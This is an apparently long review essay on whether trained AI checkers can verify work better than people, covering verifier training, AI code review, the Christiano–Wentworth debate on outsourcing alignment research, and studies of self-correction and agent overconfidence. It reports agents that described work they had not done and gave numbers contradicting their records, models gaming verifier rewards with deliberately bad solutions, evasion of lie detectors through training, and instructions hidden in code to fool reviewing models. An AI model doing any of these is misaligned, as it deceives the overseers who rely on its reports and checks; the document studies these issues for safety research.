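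Developers can train a model to check work by rewarding it for correct verdicts, just as they can reward a model for correct answers. Suppose a model attempts 1,000 mathematics problems and a program marks each attempt using an answer key. The developers then ask a second model to judge the attempts without seeing the key, and reward each verdict that matches the program's mark. They hope this trains a verifier that can also judge work that has no key.

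That verifier can then score a generator's work during training. As the generator improves, it makes fewer obvious mistakes, and the subtler ones that remain give the verifier harder examples to learn from. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes this cycle for mathematical proofs. Training that involves verification may also improve work that nobody checks. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that training a generator to use a verifier's feedback also improved its first attempts. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that rewarding a model only for judging its own work made it about as good at solving problems as standard training did.

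Christiano favoured something similar in 2022, for safety reasons. He doubted that any fixed reward would stay safe if an arbitrarily capable AI pursued it as hard as it could, and he was most hopeful about a reward that "gets smarter in parallel with the agent".

A model trained both to write solutions and to check them can also earn easy rewards for spotting bad solutions by writing ones that are blank or obviously wrong. *$V_1$* (2026) prevents this by training the verifier only on pairs of solutions in which at least one is correct.

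Training a verifier is harder when there is no answer key to supply the correct verdicts. Leike, by then at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the company's researchers on AI supervision spent a good part of 2025 on "hard fuzzy tasks", where quality is a matter of judgement, without much progress. Their best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which they had reliable labels did not benefit from reasoning. So far, the case for training verifiers is stronger where Wei's conditions already hold than in the work that people find hardest to judge.

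### Volume and patience

In *Agentic Code Review*, software engineer Osmani (2026) explains that review used to keep pace with coding because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it. Coding agents ended that advantage, but Osmani now uses the same agents to sort through incoming pull requests.

Martin Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, goes much further, arguing in *The End of Code Review* (2026) that agents should replace mandatory human review of most changes. Monperrus argues that people faced with hundreds of plausible lines tend to approve them because they look right and the tests pass, so their approval delays the work but gives little assurance. An agent can consult the whole file, its tests and its history, then fix a fault and rerun the tests. Monperrus gives the rule "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker" in a separate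 essay that extends the argument to scientific papers.

People would still approve high-risk changes, new designs, and regulated code for which a named person is legally responsible. They would also step in when an agent was unsure. This would reserve human attention for the cases that need it, provided the agents recognise those cases.

Much of Monperrus's evidence concerns writing code. By late 2025 the best agents could resolve more than 70% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, but that does not show how well they judge somebody else's solution. On review, Monperrus cites studies from 2022 and 2023 in which models' comments were roughly comparable to those of trained reviewers, and research suggesting that human reviewers rarely catch deep errors in logic. If so, models could match human reviewers and still miss most of these errors, and a company that replaced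 its reviewers with models might lose little without becoming much surer that its code is correct.

Monperrus concedes that a reviewing model may approve a fault it does not recognise, or share the blind spots of the model that wrote the code. One proposed remedy is to require several different models to agree before a change goes through. If three models each miss 20% of faults, all three will miss only 0.8% if their misses are independent, but still 20% if they all miss the same faults. An attacker could also hide instructions to the reviewing model in the code, and Monperrus acknowledges that nobody has a complete defence against this.

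AI review could still be worthwhile without being better than human review. Suppose a human reviewer catches 60% of the faults in the changes they read, but has time to read only half of the changes. If the faults are evenly spread, the reviewer catches 30% of them overall. An AI that reads every change and catches 40% of the faults does better overall, even though the human is better at finding faults in any given change. The volume of changes is therefore a reason to use AI checkers widely, but it is not evidence that they have better judgement.

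The economist Tom Cunningham expects this kind of checking to spread well beyond software. In *LLM verification* (2025), he predicts that documents will come with a checklist showing which models have confirmed that the facts are accurate, the reasoning is consistent and the main idea is new. A tax return could come with a check against each relevant rule, and a legal memo with a check of its citations. He thinks models may turn out to be better at refereeing work than at writing it, which would help people without credentials, because readers could rely on the check instead of the author's reputation.

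Cunningham also sketches why cheap generation and cheap checking are worth more together. Suppose somebody has n ideas of unknown value and pays a cost c to find out what each one is worth. They check ideas one at a time and use the best they have found. The expected value of doing this well is

V = ∫₀^σ [1 − F(t)ⁿ] dt,

where F(t) is the chance that an idea is worth no more than t. The cutoff σ is the point at which one more check would, on average, gain exactly what it costs, so the person stops once they have an idea worth more than σ. If ideas are equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1, σ is 1 − √(2c), which gives these values:

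| Cost of each check | One idea | Ten ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.500 |
| 0.005 | 0.495 | 0.871 |

Having ten ideas instead of one adds 0.125 when checking is hard, and easier checking adds 0.120 when there is only one idea. Together they add 0.496, about twice the sum of the separate gains. But in the model, each check reveals an idea's true value. If the checker is unreliable, having more ideas also gives a bad one more chances to look like the best. Cunningham calls the models "very hasty", and notes that checking remains hard when the answer has to be found out in the world, as it does for a medical treatment.

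### What the view must show

To show that AI checks work better than people, researchers need to have AI and people judge the same items and score both against a standard that neither supplied. They also need to report false alarms, the share of errors caught, and how much time and help the people had, because an AI might beat a reviewer who has five minutes but lose to an expert who has a day.

The advantage must also last as generators improve. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) compared two verifiers, one kept fixed while the generator trained and one trained alongside it. The fixed verifier's error rate rose, while the other's fell. This supports training the verifier and generator together, but it also means a verifier's good results with one generator may not hold for a newer one.

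Missed faults matter more as the volume of work grows. If a generator produces 100 pieces of work a week, half of them faulty, and a verifier catches 80% of the faulty ones, 10 get through. A better generator might produce 1,000 pieces a week with only 10% faulty, but if the faults are subtler and the verifier catches only 40% of them, 60 get through. At the original 80% catch rate, 20 would get through.

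Leike's talk describes a way to measure how well evaluators check work when no answer key exists. Researchers take a real piece of work and plant a subtle flaw in a copy. They show each evaluator either the original or the flawed copy, and compare how often people find the flaw with and without an AI assistant. The same trial could also compare an AI working alone against people. But planted flaws may differ from natural ones, and a model might recognise the kind of flaw that a model would plant. Researchers also have to know that the change they made is a flaw. In 2026 Leike wrote that people can still read and understand what models produce, and that many current methods will not work the same way once they can't.

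## The view that trained checking fails where it is most needed

Sceptics mostly accept that developers can train AI to check work well when there is an answer key, but they doubt that this training helps with work nobody knows how to mark, where a missed fault may also do the most harm. Much of the argument concerns alignment research, because some researchers hope to hand it over to AI, and nobody has a test for whether an AI system far more capable than people is safe.

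### Ruling out every flaw

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth argues that people get the idea that checking is easy from problems such as Sudoku, which are in the class NP, meaning their solutions are easy to check. Checking may well be easier than solving within that class, but that doesn't make it easier elsewhere. His counterexample is programs that halt, meaning they eventually stop running. Anyone can write one, such as a program that prints a word and stops, but no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it halts.

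Christiano replied that this compares making an easy case with judging a hard one. Anyone can make a pile of sand more than six inches tall by making it 12 inches tall, while confirming that a pile of 6.0000001 inches is tall enough takes very precise instruments. But a customer doesn't have to judge that pile and can ask for a taller one. An employer can likewise send back any program that doesn't obviously halt.

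Wentworth answered that this is much less useful against an author who is trying to fool the checker, because deceptive work can look clear. Suppose a program has 100 parts, and a reviewer has time to read only 90 of them but finds every flaw in those 90. If an accidental flaw is equally likely to be in any part, the reviewer catches it 90% of the time. An author who knows which 10 parts the reviewer will skip can hide a flaw there every time. The reviewer can reject the program after finding one flaw, but has to check all 100 parts to be sure it is sound.

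Christiano's best reply is that people can share this work with AI, as in Leike's example of confirming reported bugs. If necessary, they can confirm a security hole by carrying out the attack. Christiano looked at entries to a contest for writing harmful code that looks innocent, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once somebody pointed them out. Wentworth thought this was weak evidence, since people would rarely notice the tricks that are hardest to recognise.

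The reply also leaves open what to conclude when the AI reports nothing. Suppose 20% of programs have a serious hole and the AI finds 80% of those holes, with no false alarms. Of every 100 programs, 84 get no report, and four of those 84, or one in 21, have a hole. That rate may be acceptable for a small shop's website but not for the controls of a power station. Christiano argues that delegation only requires a meaningful chance of catching bad work. His argument is most convincing when the people in charge can survive the failures they miss and correct them afterwards.

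### Buyers who cannot judge the work

*Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* opens with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The client doesn't understand the subject well enough to see that the request is impossible. Wentworth's other argument is that something like this happens by default when people outsource intellectual work they could not do themselves.

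In the discussion that followed, he gave the example of an uncle in the septic business who hired somebody to build an app for tracking customers. The uncle could see that the app was slow and buggy. But he could not tell in advance which developers were competent, and finding out by trial would have meant paying each of them to build the whole app. Wentworth makes a broader claim in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. He expects that if he researched a random object in his house, he would find faults that he would gladly have paid to avoid. Buyers don't notice such faults, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them.

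Critics replied that people successfully outsource intellectual work all the time, and that most white-collar jobs consist of it. Any customer can see whether an iPhone makes calls, even though no individual could design one alone. A government can run a trial to find out whether a vaccine works, even if it could not develop one.

Wentworth thinks outsourcing usually succeeds for a different reason: the work is fairly standardised, and experts can tell when other experts do it badly. Placebos easily fool patients, for example, but doctors have at least some idea of which treatments could work. He also expects most failures to be mild, and still sees a real chance that people could successfully outsource most alignment work to AI.

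The success of white-collar work fits both explanations, but they differ on what happens when AI produces work that no human expert can judge. Buyers can still manage if the results reveal the quality, as they do with a phone, but if they relied mainly on other experts, they lose that safeguard. One of Wentworth's critics accepted that some work has neither revealing results nor experts who can judge it. Louis XV of France could have offered a fortune for a smallpox vaccine, but nobody at the time had a standard way to test whether a medicine worked.

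### Training without known answers

Researchers need programs whose security holes they already know about to find out whether an AI catches 80% of them, and they need many more such programs to train it. These known verdicts, called labels, can't be supplied by people who are unable to tell good answers from bad.

Yudkowsky raised this problem in response to a proposal for handing safety work to AI. He imagined that in 2020 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded AI safety research, wanted an AI that would tell it if its forecast of human-level AI in 2050 was groundless. The foundation could train the AI only on its own material. Whenever the foundation held an essay contest to find its mistakes, its judges gave the prize to someone who argued that AI was even less of a risk than they thought. An AI trained on those verdicts would learn to write reassuring essays, and more verdicts from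 the same judges would not help.

The proposal's author agreed that training an AI to tell people what they want to hear would fail, and described a more gradual approach. Developers would first build an AI that faithfully imitates an excellent researcher doing three months of work. That AI would build and check one that can do six months of work, and the process would continue up to many decades of work, so no AI would have to judge a successor very different from itself.

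Errors could still accumulate. Going from three months of work to about a thousand years takes 12 doublings. If each handover independently had a 95% chance of preserving the AI's honesty and judgement, the whole chain would have about a 54% chance of success. The author answered that each AI would look for faults in its successors and repair them. This makes failures less likely to add up, but it assumes that the AI can recognise a fault. The author also said that the chain was mainly an illustration, and that in practice they expected developers to train AI mostly on tasks with automatic scores. Such training doesn't need human verdicts, but it only helps if the skills learned carry over to tasks without automatic scores.

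Another participant suggested keeping some tests out of training. If developers train a model until a lie detector stops going off, they may have taught it to evade the detector. Models have much less opportunity to learn evasion if developers use the detector only to choose between finished models. Critics doubted that developers could tell whether they had removed the dishonesty or just lost the ability to detect it. Planting known flaws in good work, as Leike suggests, provides some reliable labels, but only for the kinds of flaw people know how to plant.

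The alignment researcher Leo Gao explains why the shortage of labels might affect safety more than other AI research. In his scenario, human-level AI arrives soon and closely resembles current systems, and each AI then builds its successor. He expects that one of these AIs will eventually be able to build a more capable successor but unable to ensure that the successor is safe. People can test for extreme capability by asking a system to make a trillion dollars, since even cheating on that scale takes great capability. Testing for safety requires telling honest behaviour from a successful trick, which gets harder as the system gets smarter.

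Gao grants that ordinary progress in capability is also hard to measure, since developers routinely tune models to benchmarks. He thinks one solution might be to demand something stricter than safety but easier to check, which resembles Christiano's advice to send back unclear work. Gao's approach would take more computing, and it would work only if someone could find a suitable requirement that AI could meet.

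### Research that experiments can test

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, partly because the same difficulties hold back other work. Companies that want AI to do biology or improve AI systems also need to know whether the results are good, so they have a strong incentive to find better ways of checking. But he adds that mistakes in those fields may matter less, and that solutions may arrive too late to help with alignment.

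Carlsmith separates research that experiments or formal proofs can test from what he calls conceptual research, where neither helps much. The distinction depends on how people can evaluate an idea, regardless of how much thought went into it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it falls in the first category because physicists could test its predictions. He thinks much of alignment research does too. He is cautiously optimistic that developers could build an AI as good at alignment research as the best people without needing major advances that only philosophical argument could assess.

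In the comments on Carlsmith's essay, Wentworth objected that even ordinary experiments depend on conceptual judgement. He had been looking up how long cells take to reabsorb neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells, and found one figure of about one millisecond and another of about ten. Repeating both experiments would confirm both numbers. He believed one group had measured something else without realising it. Carlsmith replied that once somebody suggests this explanation, biologists can probably test it.

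That answer deals with suggestions an AI makes, but Wentworth also worried about the ones it leaves out. If he asks a model whether a paper is missing an important idea, he can usually check any idea it names, but he can't check the answer "nope, looks good". Carlsmith pointed out that the same is true when developers ask AI for a better model design, and asked why alignment should be harder. Wentworth largely accepted the comparison, but took it to mean that current training methods might also fail to make AI good at ordinary science. By the end, they disagreed less about alignment than about how capable those methods can make AI in any field where good work depends on noticing what is missing.

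### Whether success on checkable tasks carries over

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on open-ended tasks and its performance on verifiable ones, where success can be checked automatically. The benchmark record behind Wei's verifier's law may not show such a gap, since few popular benchmarks are hard to check. Wentworth sees a similar bias in everyday life, where people are more willing to outsource work when they can easily judge the result.

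The main evidence that Kapoor and his co-authors offer is a study by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, which gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents handled nearly all the engineering themselves, but the original authors scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had dropped promising ideas after small, weak experiments.

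The agents also had their drafts reviewed by an AI that saw only the finished document. It never recommended acceptance and raised many of the criticisms the experts later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI may be better at judging research than at doing it, but acknowledge they cannot tell how accurate the reviewer was. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. A separate AI review tool recommended accepting early drafts.

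The study covered only two papers, and the experts knew that AI had written what they were grading. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that their well-known position in this debate could influence their research. More importantly, a single study can show that a gap exists, but not that it is growing.

Other results also show that AI does poorly on open-ended work. In *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), nine agents wrote follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, under conditions set by scientists who were planning such work themselves. None of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agents had not done or gave numbers that contradicted the agents' own records. The scientists set a standard without having a reference solution, and part of the checking involved comparing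 claims with records. The evaluation nonprofit METR tested judgement more directly and found that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026).

The best reply is that AI is behind on these tasks but improving quickly. Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, argues that tasks differ only in how easy they are to verify, and that skill on the easier ones carries over to the harder ones. In one of his examples, experts and models scored more than 1,000 arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. The models' scores have moved steadily closer to the experts', and if the trend since 2023 continues, they will match in the first half of 2028. On a benchmark of realistic legal tasks, GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026, while GPT-6.2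 completed about 16% in November.

These results make it hard to argue that AI improves only where an automatic check exists. They are weaker evidence that AI will judge better than people. Scoring a model by its agreement with experts can show that it is catching up with them, but once it matches them, researchers need another standard to tell whether a disagreement is a better judgement or a mistake. Todd also points to rising sales of AI-written books and legal software, but this would not persuade Wentworth, who thinks buyers regularly miss serious faults.

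Todd and Kapoor could both be right for a while. If AI's score rose from 50% to 95% on checkable tasks and from 10% to 40% on open-ended ones, it would have improved quickly on both, and the gap would have grown from 40 points to 55.

Difficulty in checking doesn't explain every failure either, since a good idea can be hard to find even when it is easy to recognise. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one. The researchers could measure the results, but the agents' best attempts achieved only 15% of the human method's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

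### Where the views make different predictions

Christiano and Wentworth disagree about how long people need to recognise a flaw once somebody has pointed it out, which researchers could measure. Christiano suggested looking for flaws that take a person an hour, ten hours or 100 hours to recognise in this way. People can go on supervising checkers that are better than they are if the flaws AI finds stay quick to confirm as models improve. If confirmation takes longer and longer, people will run short of time to check the AI's reports of flaws, much as Catalini and colleagues expect them to run short of time to check the work itself.

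Those who favour trained checkers should expect training on problems with answer keys to help a checker catch a larger share of the errors in work that has no answer key. Sceptics expect little improvement on such work, or improvement only at finding familiar kinds of error. Researchers could test this by having a checker judge predictions about experiments that nobody has run yet, then running the experiments to see which predictions were right.

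Companies that replace human reviewers with AI will also provide evidence. If trained checkers are good enough, serious failures should not become more common in the following years. But if the sceptics are right, faults that tests and users don't reveal might accumulate even as the others decline, so few failures in the first year would be only weak evidence that the checkers work.

Wentworth also thinks that people use many poor algorithms without realising it. He therefore expects AI systems to become at least 100 times more efficient soon after AI, working on its own, becomes better than people at developing numerical algorithms. Wentworth says Christiano expects smoother progress, because users who can recognise bad tools will already have replaced most of them.

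## Whether a model that gets better at the work gets better at checking it

In experiments since 2023, stronger models have usually found more of the errors in a given set of work, but their own errors have also been harder to find, so they have often gained little from checking themselves. If getting better at the work were enough to make a model a good checker, developers would have little need to train verifiers, and it would matter less that nobody can supply labels for the hardest tasks.

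### Self-correction since 2023

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested whether a model can improve an answer by rereading it. They had models answer a question, review the answer for problems, then answer again using the review. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

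Earlier studies had reported gains on the same tests, but Huang and colleagues found that the experimenters had used the answer key to stop the model from revising once it got an answer right. With that help, GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% on the common-sense test. The key kept the model from abandoning right answers, and on multiple-choice questions it also ruled out wrong options, leaving fewer to guess from. Without the key, GPT-3.5 changed right answers on GSM8K to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

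Other apparent gains came from extra attempts or better instructions. Three copies of a model that debated for two rounds got 83.0% of the GSM8K problems right, but taking the most common of nine independent answers, which used the same number of responses, got 88.2%. In a constrained writing task, earlier researchers had given the model clearer instructions for revising than for the first draft. When Huang and colleagues put those instructions in the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8%, and revising lowered the score to 75.1%.

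Developers have since trained models specifically to revise their work. SCoRe, for example, uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to correct itself over several turns (*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, 2026). Newer models also do better on at least some tasks when simply asked to look again. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues tested this on several models in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026). One task was to set variables to true or false so that a logical formula held, which is hard to do but easy to check. Another was to answer multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning.

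| Model | Logic, first answer | Logic, revised | Exam, first answer | Exam, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% | 65.0% | 9.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 11.0% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% | 13.5% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 82.9% | 16.5% | 23.5% |
| Gemini Pro (3 for logic, 2.5 for exam) | 97.0% | 100% | 34.2% | 35.4% |

Every model improved on both tasks, but the gains on the exam are poor evidence that the models recognised their errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected about 12% of its wrong exam answers and changed 77% of its right ones to wrong ones. Its score rose only because it started with far more wrong answers than right ones. If each question had five options, random guessing would have scored 20%, so a model that started at 11% could improve just by guessing again. On the logic problems, the same model corrected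 about 74% of its wrong answers and kept all of its right ones, which suggests that it could tell right answers from wrong ones.

Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with taking the most common of several answers, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempt. But the results fit the view that self-correction depends on how easily a model can check the answer. Within a broader reasoning benchmark, revision also tended to help more on the kinds of problem that two AI judges had rated easier to verify.

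The strongest model in the table gained least, partly because it had little room to improve on the logic problems. Its remaining errors may also be harder to recognise. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that two weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one, and suggested that stronger models make "deeper" errors that are harder to correct.

### Better checkers facing subtler errors

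Song and colleagues tested how this balance changes as models grow. They used models from 2023 and 2024 that had been trained only on large amounts of text, without later training to follow instructions or reason. Each model wrote 128 answers to every problem and judged each answer once. They then kept the highest-scoring answers and measured how much accuracy improved.

In mathematics, with a suitable way of scoring answers, the relative gap rose by about the same number of percentage points with each tenfold increase in the computation used in training. With nearly all the scoring methods, filtering brought no improvement for the smallest models.

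The relative gap also rises when only the generator improves, so a rising gap doesn't prove that a model has become better at checking. To separate the two effects, Song and colleagues had models of different sizes judge each other's work. The table gives the absolute gap in percentage points for the Qwen-2 family on GSM8K, with the verifier reasoning about each answer before scoring it. Sizes are in billions of parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns.

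| Size of generator | 0.5B verifier | 1.5B verifier | 7B verifier | 72B verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.6 | 2.4 | 5.1 | 21.6 |
| 1.5B | 0.1 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 15.1 |
| 7B | −1.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 5.3 |
| 72B | −3.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.3 |

Larger models were better at checking the same work. Filtering the smallest model's answers improved accuracy by 0.6 points when that model checked them and by 21.6 points when the largest did. But when the largest model checked its own answers, accuracy rose by only 2.3 points, partly because it made fewer errors and partly, the researchers suggest, because those errors were harder to detect. From the smallest model to the largest, the gains from self-checking were 0.6, 2.8, 2.0 and 2.3 points, so they did not rise steadily after the second size. Using the smallest model to check the largest one's answers lowered accuracy, because the smallest model was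 more likely to reject a correct answer than a wrong one.

The more recent *Blind Spots* (2026) also finds that stronger models are better at picking out good work. It tested models on tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. Each model was given 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, and asked to choose the one most likely to have succeeded. The larger GLM-5.2 chose better than the small models. On one set of tasks, its lead over another model, Tmax-9B, grew from 3.3 points with eight attempts to choose from to 6.8 points with 32. With enough attempts, small models came closer to the larger one in how many tasks they could solve at least once, but they remained much worse at recognising which attempt had worked.

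Part of such a difference may come from how people ask for the judgement. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that smaller models were at most about 10% less accurate than the leading ones, but up to about 25% less consistent when they judged the same proof repeatedly. A set of specialised prompts brought Qwen3.5-35B level with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller model apparently had the necessary mathematical skill, but didn't reliably use it when given a general request to judge the proof.

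A model needs some skill to do even a simple check. Song and colleagues gave models four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. The largest Qwen-2 model solved 8.8% of them, and filtering its answers with its own judgements raised accuracy by 17 points. The smaller Qwen-2 models gained essentially nothing. The researchers suspect that these models' training data included plenty of checked mathematics but few checked Sudoku grids.

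### When a model checks its own work

Among the 21 instruction- or reasoning-trained models that Lu and colleagues tested, those that were better at solving problems also judged answers more accurately. But they were more likely to accept wrong answers when these came from themselves or from models in the same family. This bias doesn't show up in accuracy when most answers are right. Better solvers also did not benefit more from checking their own answers.

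Reasoning training widened this difference. It raised the Qwen3 models' average problem-solving accuracy by 35.4 points and made them much more useful for checking other model families' work, but less useful for checking their own. One reason may be that they already correct some errors while writing. They may also favour their own work. Shao and colleagues likewise noticed that their proof generator passed its own flawed proofs. Song and colleagues found a more favourable trend in older models without reasoning training.

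After repeated self-training, a model also runs out of errors it can recognise. Song and colleagues repeatedly trained Qwen-1.5 models on their own answers, keeping only those the models accepted. Accuracy improved at first, but within two or three rounds the gap fell almost to zero, at a similar rate for models of different sizes. The answers also became less varied. One model became more likely to get at least one right answer in a few attempts, but less likely to do so in a large number of attempts. The researchers suggest that it had failed to recognise rare correct answers and so trained itself to stop giving them.

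A model can do better if the check adds something that was missing when it did the work. *VeriHarness* (2026), which uses the same model as generator and verifier on long tasks, describes several ways to do this. The verifier can compare separate attempts and investigate where they disagree. If two drafts of a report give different sales figures, for example, the verifier has a reason to check the accounts that it wouldn't have had from one draft alone. It can also concentrate on one claim, look up a source, redo a calculation, or use a stored list of checks, some written by people and others learned from earlier failures. The model's underlying skill stays the same, so these gains don't show that it has become a better judge.

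### Training to solve and training to verify

Comparing large and small models cannot show whether practice at the work improves checking, because larger models are better at almost everything. A more direct test is to train the same model in two ways. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* reports such a test on three sizes of Qwen2.5, using about 17,000 mathematics problems with known answers.

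The researchers trained one copy of each model with ordinary RLVR, rewarding it for solving problems. A second copy also attempted the problems, but they rewarded it only for correctly judging whether its answers were right. They used equal numbers of right and wrong answers so that the model couldn't score well by always giving the same verdict, and dropped problems on which every attempt had failed. Both copies trained for 1,000 steps with the same batch size.

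Afterwards, all the models judged solutions written by a different model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The table gives the accuracy of their verdicts.

| Model size | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

In the two smaller models, learning to solve problems did little for checking or made it worse. The largest, the 7B model, improved at checking by 4.4 points after learning to solve and 5.0 after learning to verify, a much smaller gap than in the other two. The paper's general claim that better generation does not bring better verification is too strong for the 7B model on this test. Larger models may transfer more of what they learn, but three sizes from one family are too few to establish a trend, and even the largest is small by current standards.

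The test also measured how well the models judged solutions they had not written. When the 1.5B model judged its own solutions during training, its accuracy did not improve as it learned to solve more problems. Lu and colleagues' results give a reason to expect this difference between judging one's own work and another model's. The test results are accuracy figures, so they also don't show how many more faulty solutions a user of these verifiers would catch.

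Training to verify had a more consistent effect on solving. Across six sets of mathematics problems, the models trained only to verify solved an average of 21.7%, 29.5% and 38.4%, from smallest to largest, compared with 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9% for the models trained to solve. The models trained to verify also used fewer tokens, the word fragments in which models write. The largest used about a quarter as many, and the smaller two used 24% and 41% fewer. Differences on individual problem sets were sometimes large. On the 2025 AIME contest, the 7B model trained to verify solved 11.7% of the problems, against 18.1% for the one trained to solve, though the model trained to verify did slightly better on the 2024 contest.

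The researchers think that verification training teaches a model to notice its mistakes sooner. To test this, they had GPT-4.1 insert errors into partial solutions to 1,545 problems, then asked models to continue the solutions. The model trained to verify reached the right answer much more often than the others, while training to solve helped only slightly. Another likely reason verification training helps is that the verifier saw only a problem and a proposed answer, without the reasoning, and often the only way to judge such an answer is to solve the problem. Training to verify may therefore have included a lot of practice at solving. If so, the benefit might be smaller where checking is very different from doing the work, as when checking means comparing a report's figures with its sources.

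### Recognising facts and producing them

Checking facts depends more directly on what a model has learned. Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, for example that the treatment Hoibalbali cures the disease Blue Striped Axzazari, and trained models from four families on ten wordings of each. Throughout training, they tested whether the models could state each fact, confirm it, and reject a false version.

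The models could verify the invented facts before they could state them, but with more training, their ability to state them usually caught up. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to state the invented facts collapsed, while the ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off higher. In both phases, how well a model could state a fact was a poor guide to how well it could check it.

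When the researchers changed the answer to a fact and continued training, the models switched to giving the new answer. But they often confirmed both the new and old answers, which Davidson and colleagues call a "multi-verse" state. Nothing in the new training data had indicated that the old answer was wrong. Similarly, a model updated after a company changes its refund policy might state the new policy correctly and still approve a letter that describes the old one.

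The pattern also appeared in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3. Davidson and colleagues asked these models about stock-market closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For events with little coverage, the models could neither state nor verify the results. With more coverage they could verify results that they could not reliably state, and with the most coverage they could do both. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time, but it confirmed 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of false ones.

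Suppose two people disagree about one of these scores and one of them is right. Davidson and colleagues calculate that GPT 5.4 would accept only the right score 70% of the time, only the wrong one 2.4% of the time, both about 10% of the time, and neither about 18% of the time. The calculation multiplies the separate rates, so it assumes that the model's verdicts on the two scores are independent. Asking the models to reason for longer did not close the gap, and it made the OpenAI models more likely to accept both true and false statements.

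The researchers looked for the multi-verse state in these models by asking about the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs. The models were better at rejecting another song from the top ten than one that had held the same position a week earlier or later. The models may have remembered that the song once held that position, but not when.

Song and colleagues had found almost no gap on general-knowledge questions, where filtering changed the Qwen-2 models' accuracy by less than one point. Davidson and colleagues suggest that those models had been trained on the facts often enough for generation to catch up with verification. That is hard to reconcile with the models' accuracy, which ranged from 6.5% to 41.5%. The results more likely differ because Song and colleagues had models judge their own answers, while most of Davidson and colleagues' tests supplied false ones. If a model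 has wrongly learned that a team scored 98 points, it may reject a supplied answer of 91 and still approve its own answer of 98.

### Judging whether a job is finished

Agents have to judge more than single answers, because a long job can fail at many points. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three leading models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of difficult software problems. They then showed each model its own finished change in a separate call and asked how likely the change was to be correct. The last two columns of the table give the chance that the model rated a randomly chosen successful change above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would give 50%.

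| Model | Actual success | Average estimate | Success rated above failure | Same, when told to look for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 58% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 51% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

The poor ranking is a more serious problem than the high estimates. A company could correct for optimism by lowering every estimate, but it still wouldn't know which changes to send to a person. Asking the models to look for bugs made their estimates more realistic. It may also have helped Gemini and Claude distinguish good changes from bad ones, though with only 100 tasks the improvement could be due to chance. It lowered GPT's estimates for successes and failures by about the same amount.

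In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of success because it looked consistent with the surrounding code. The reviewer that was told to look for bugs followed the data further, correctly found that another function would still leave out the new field, and gave the fix a 25% chance. But none of the reviewers could run code, so the experiment may understate how well an agent with access to tests can check its work.

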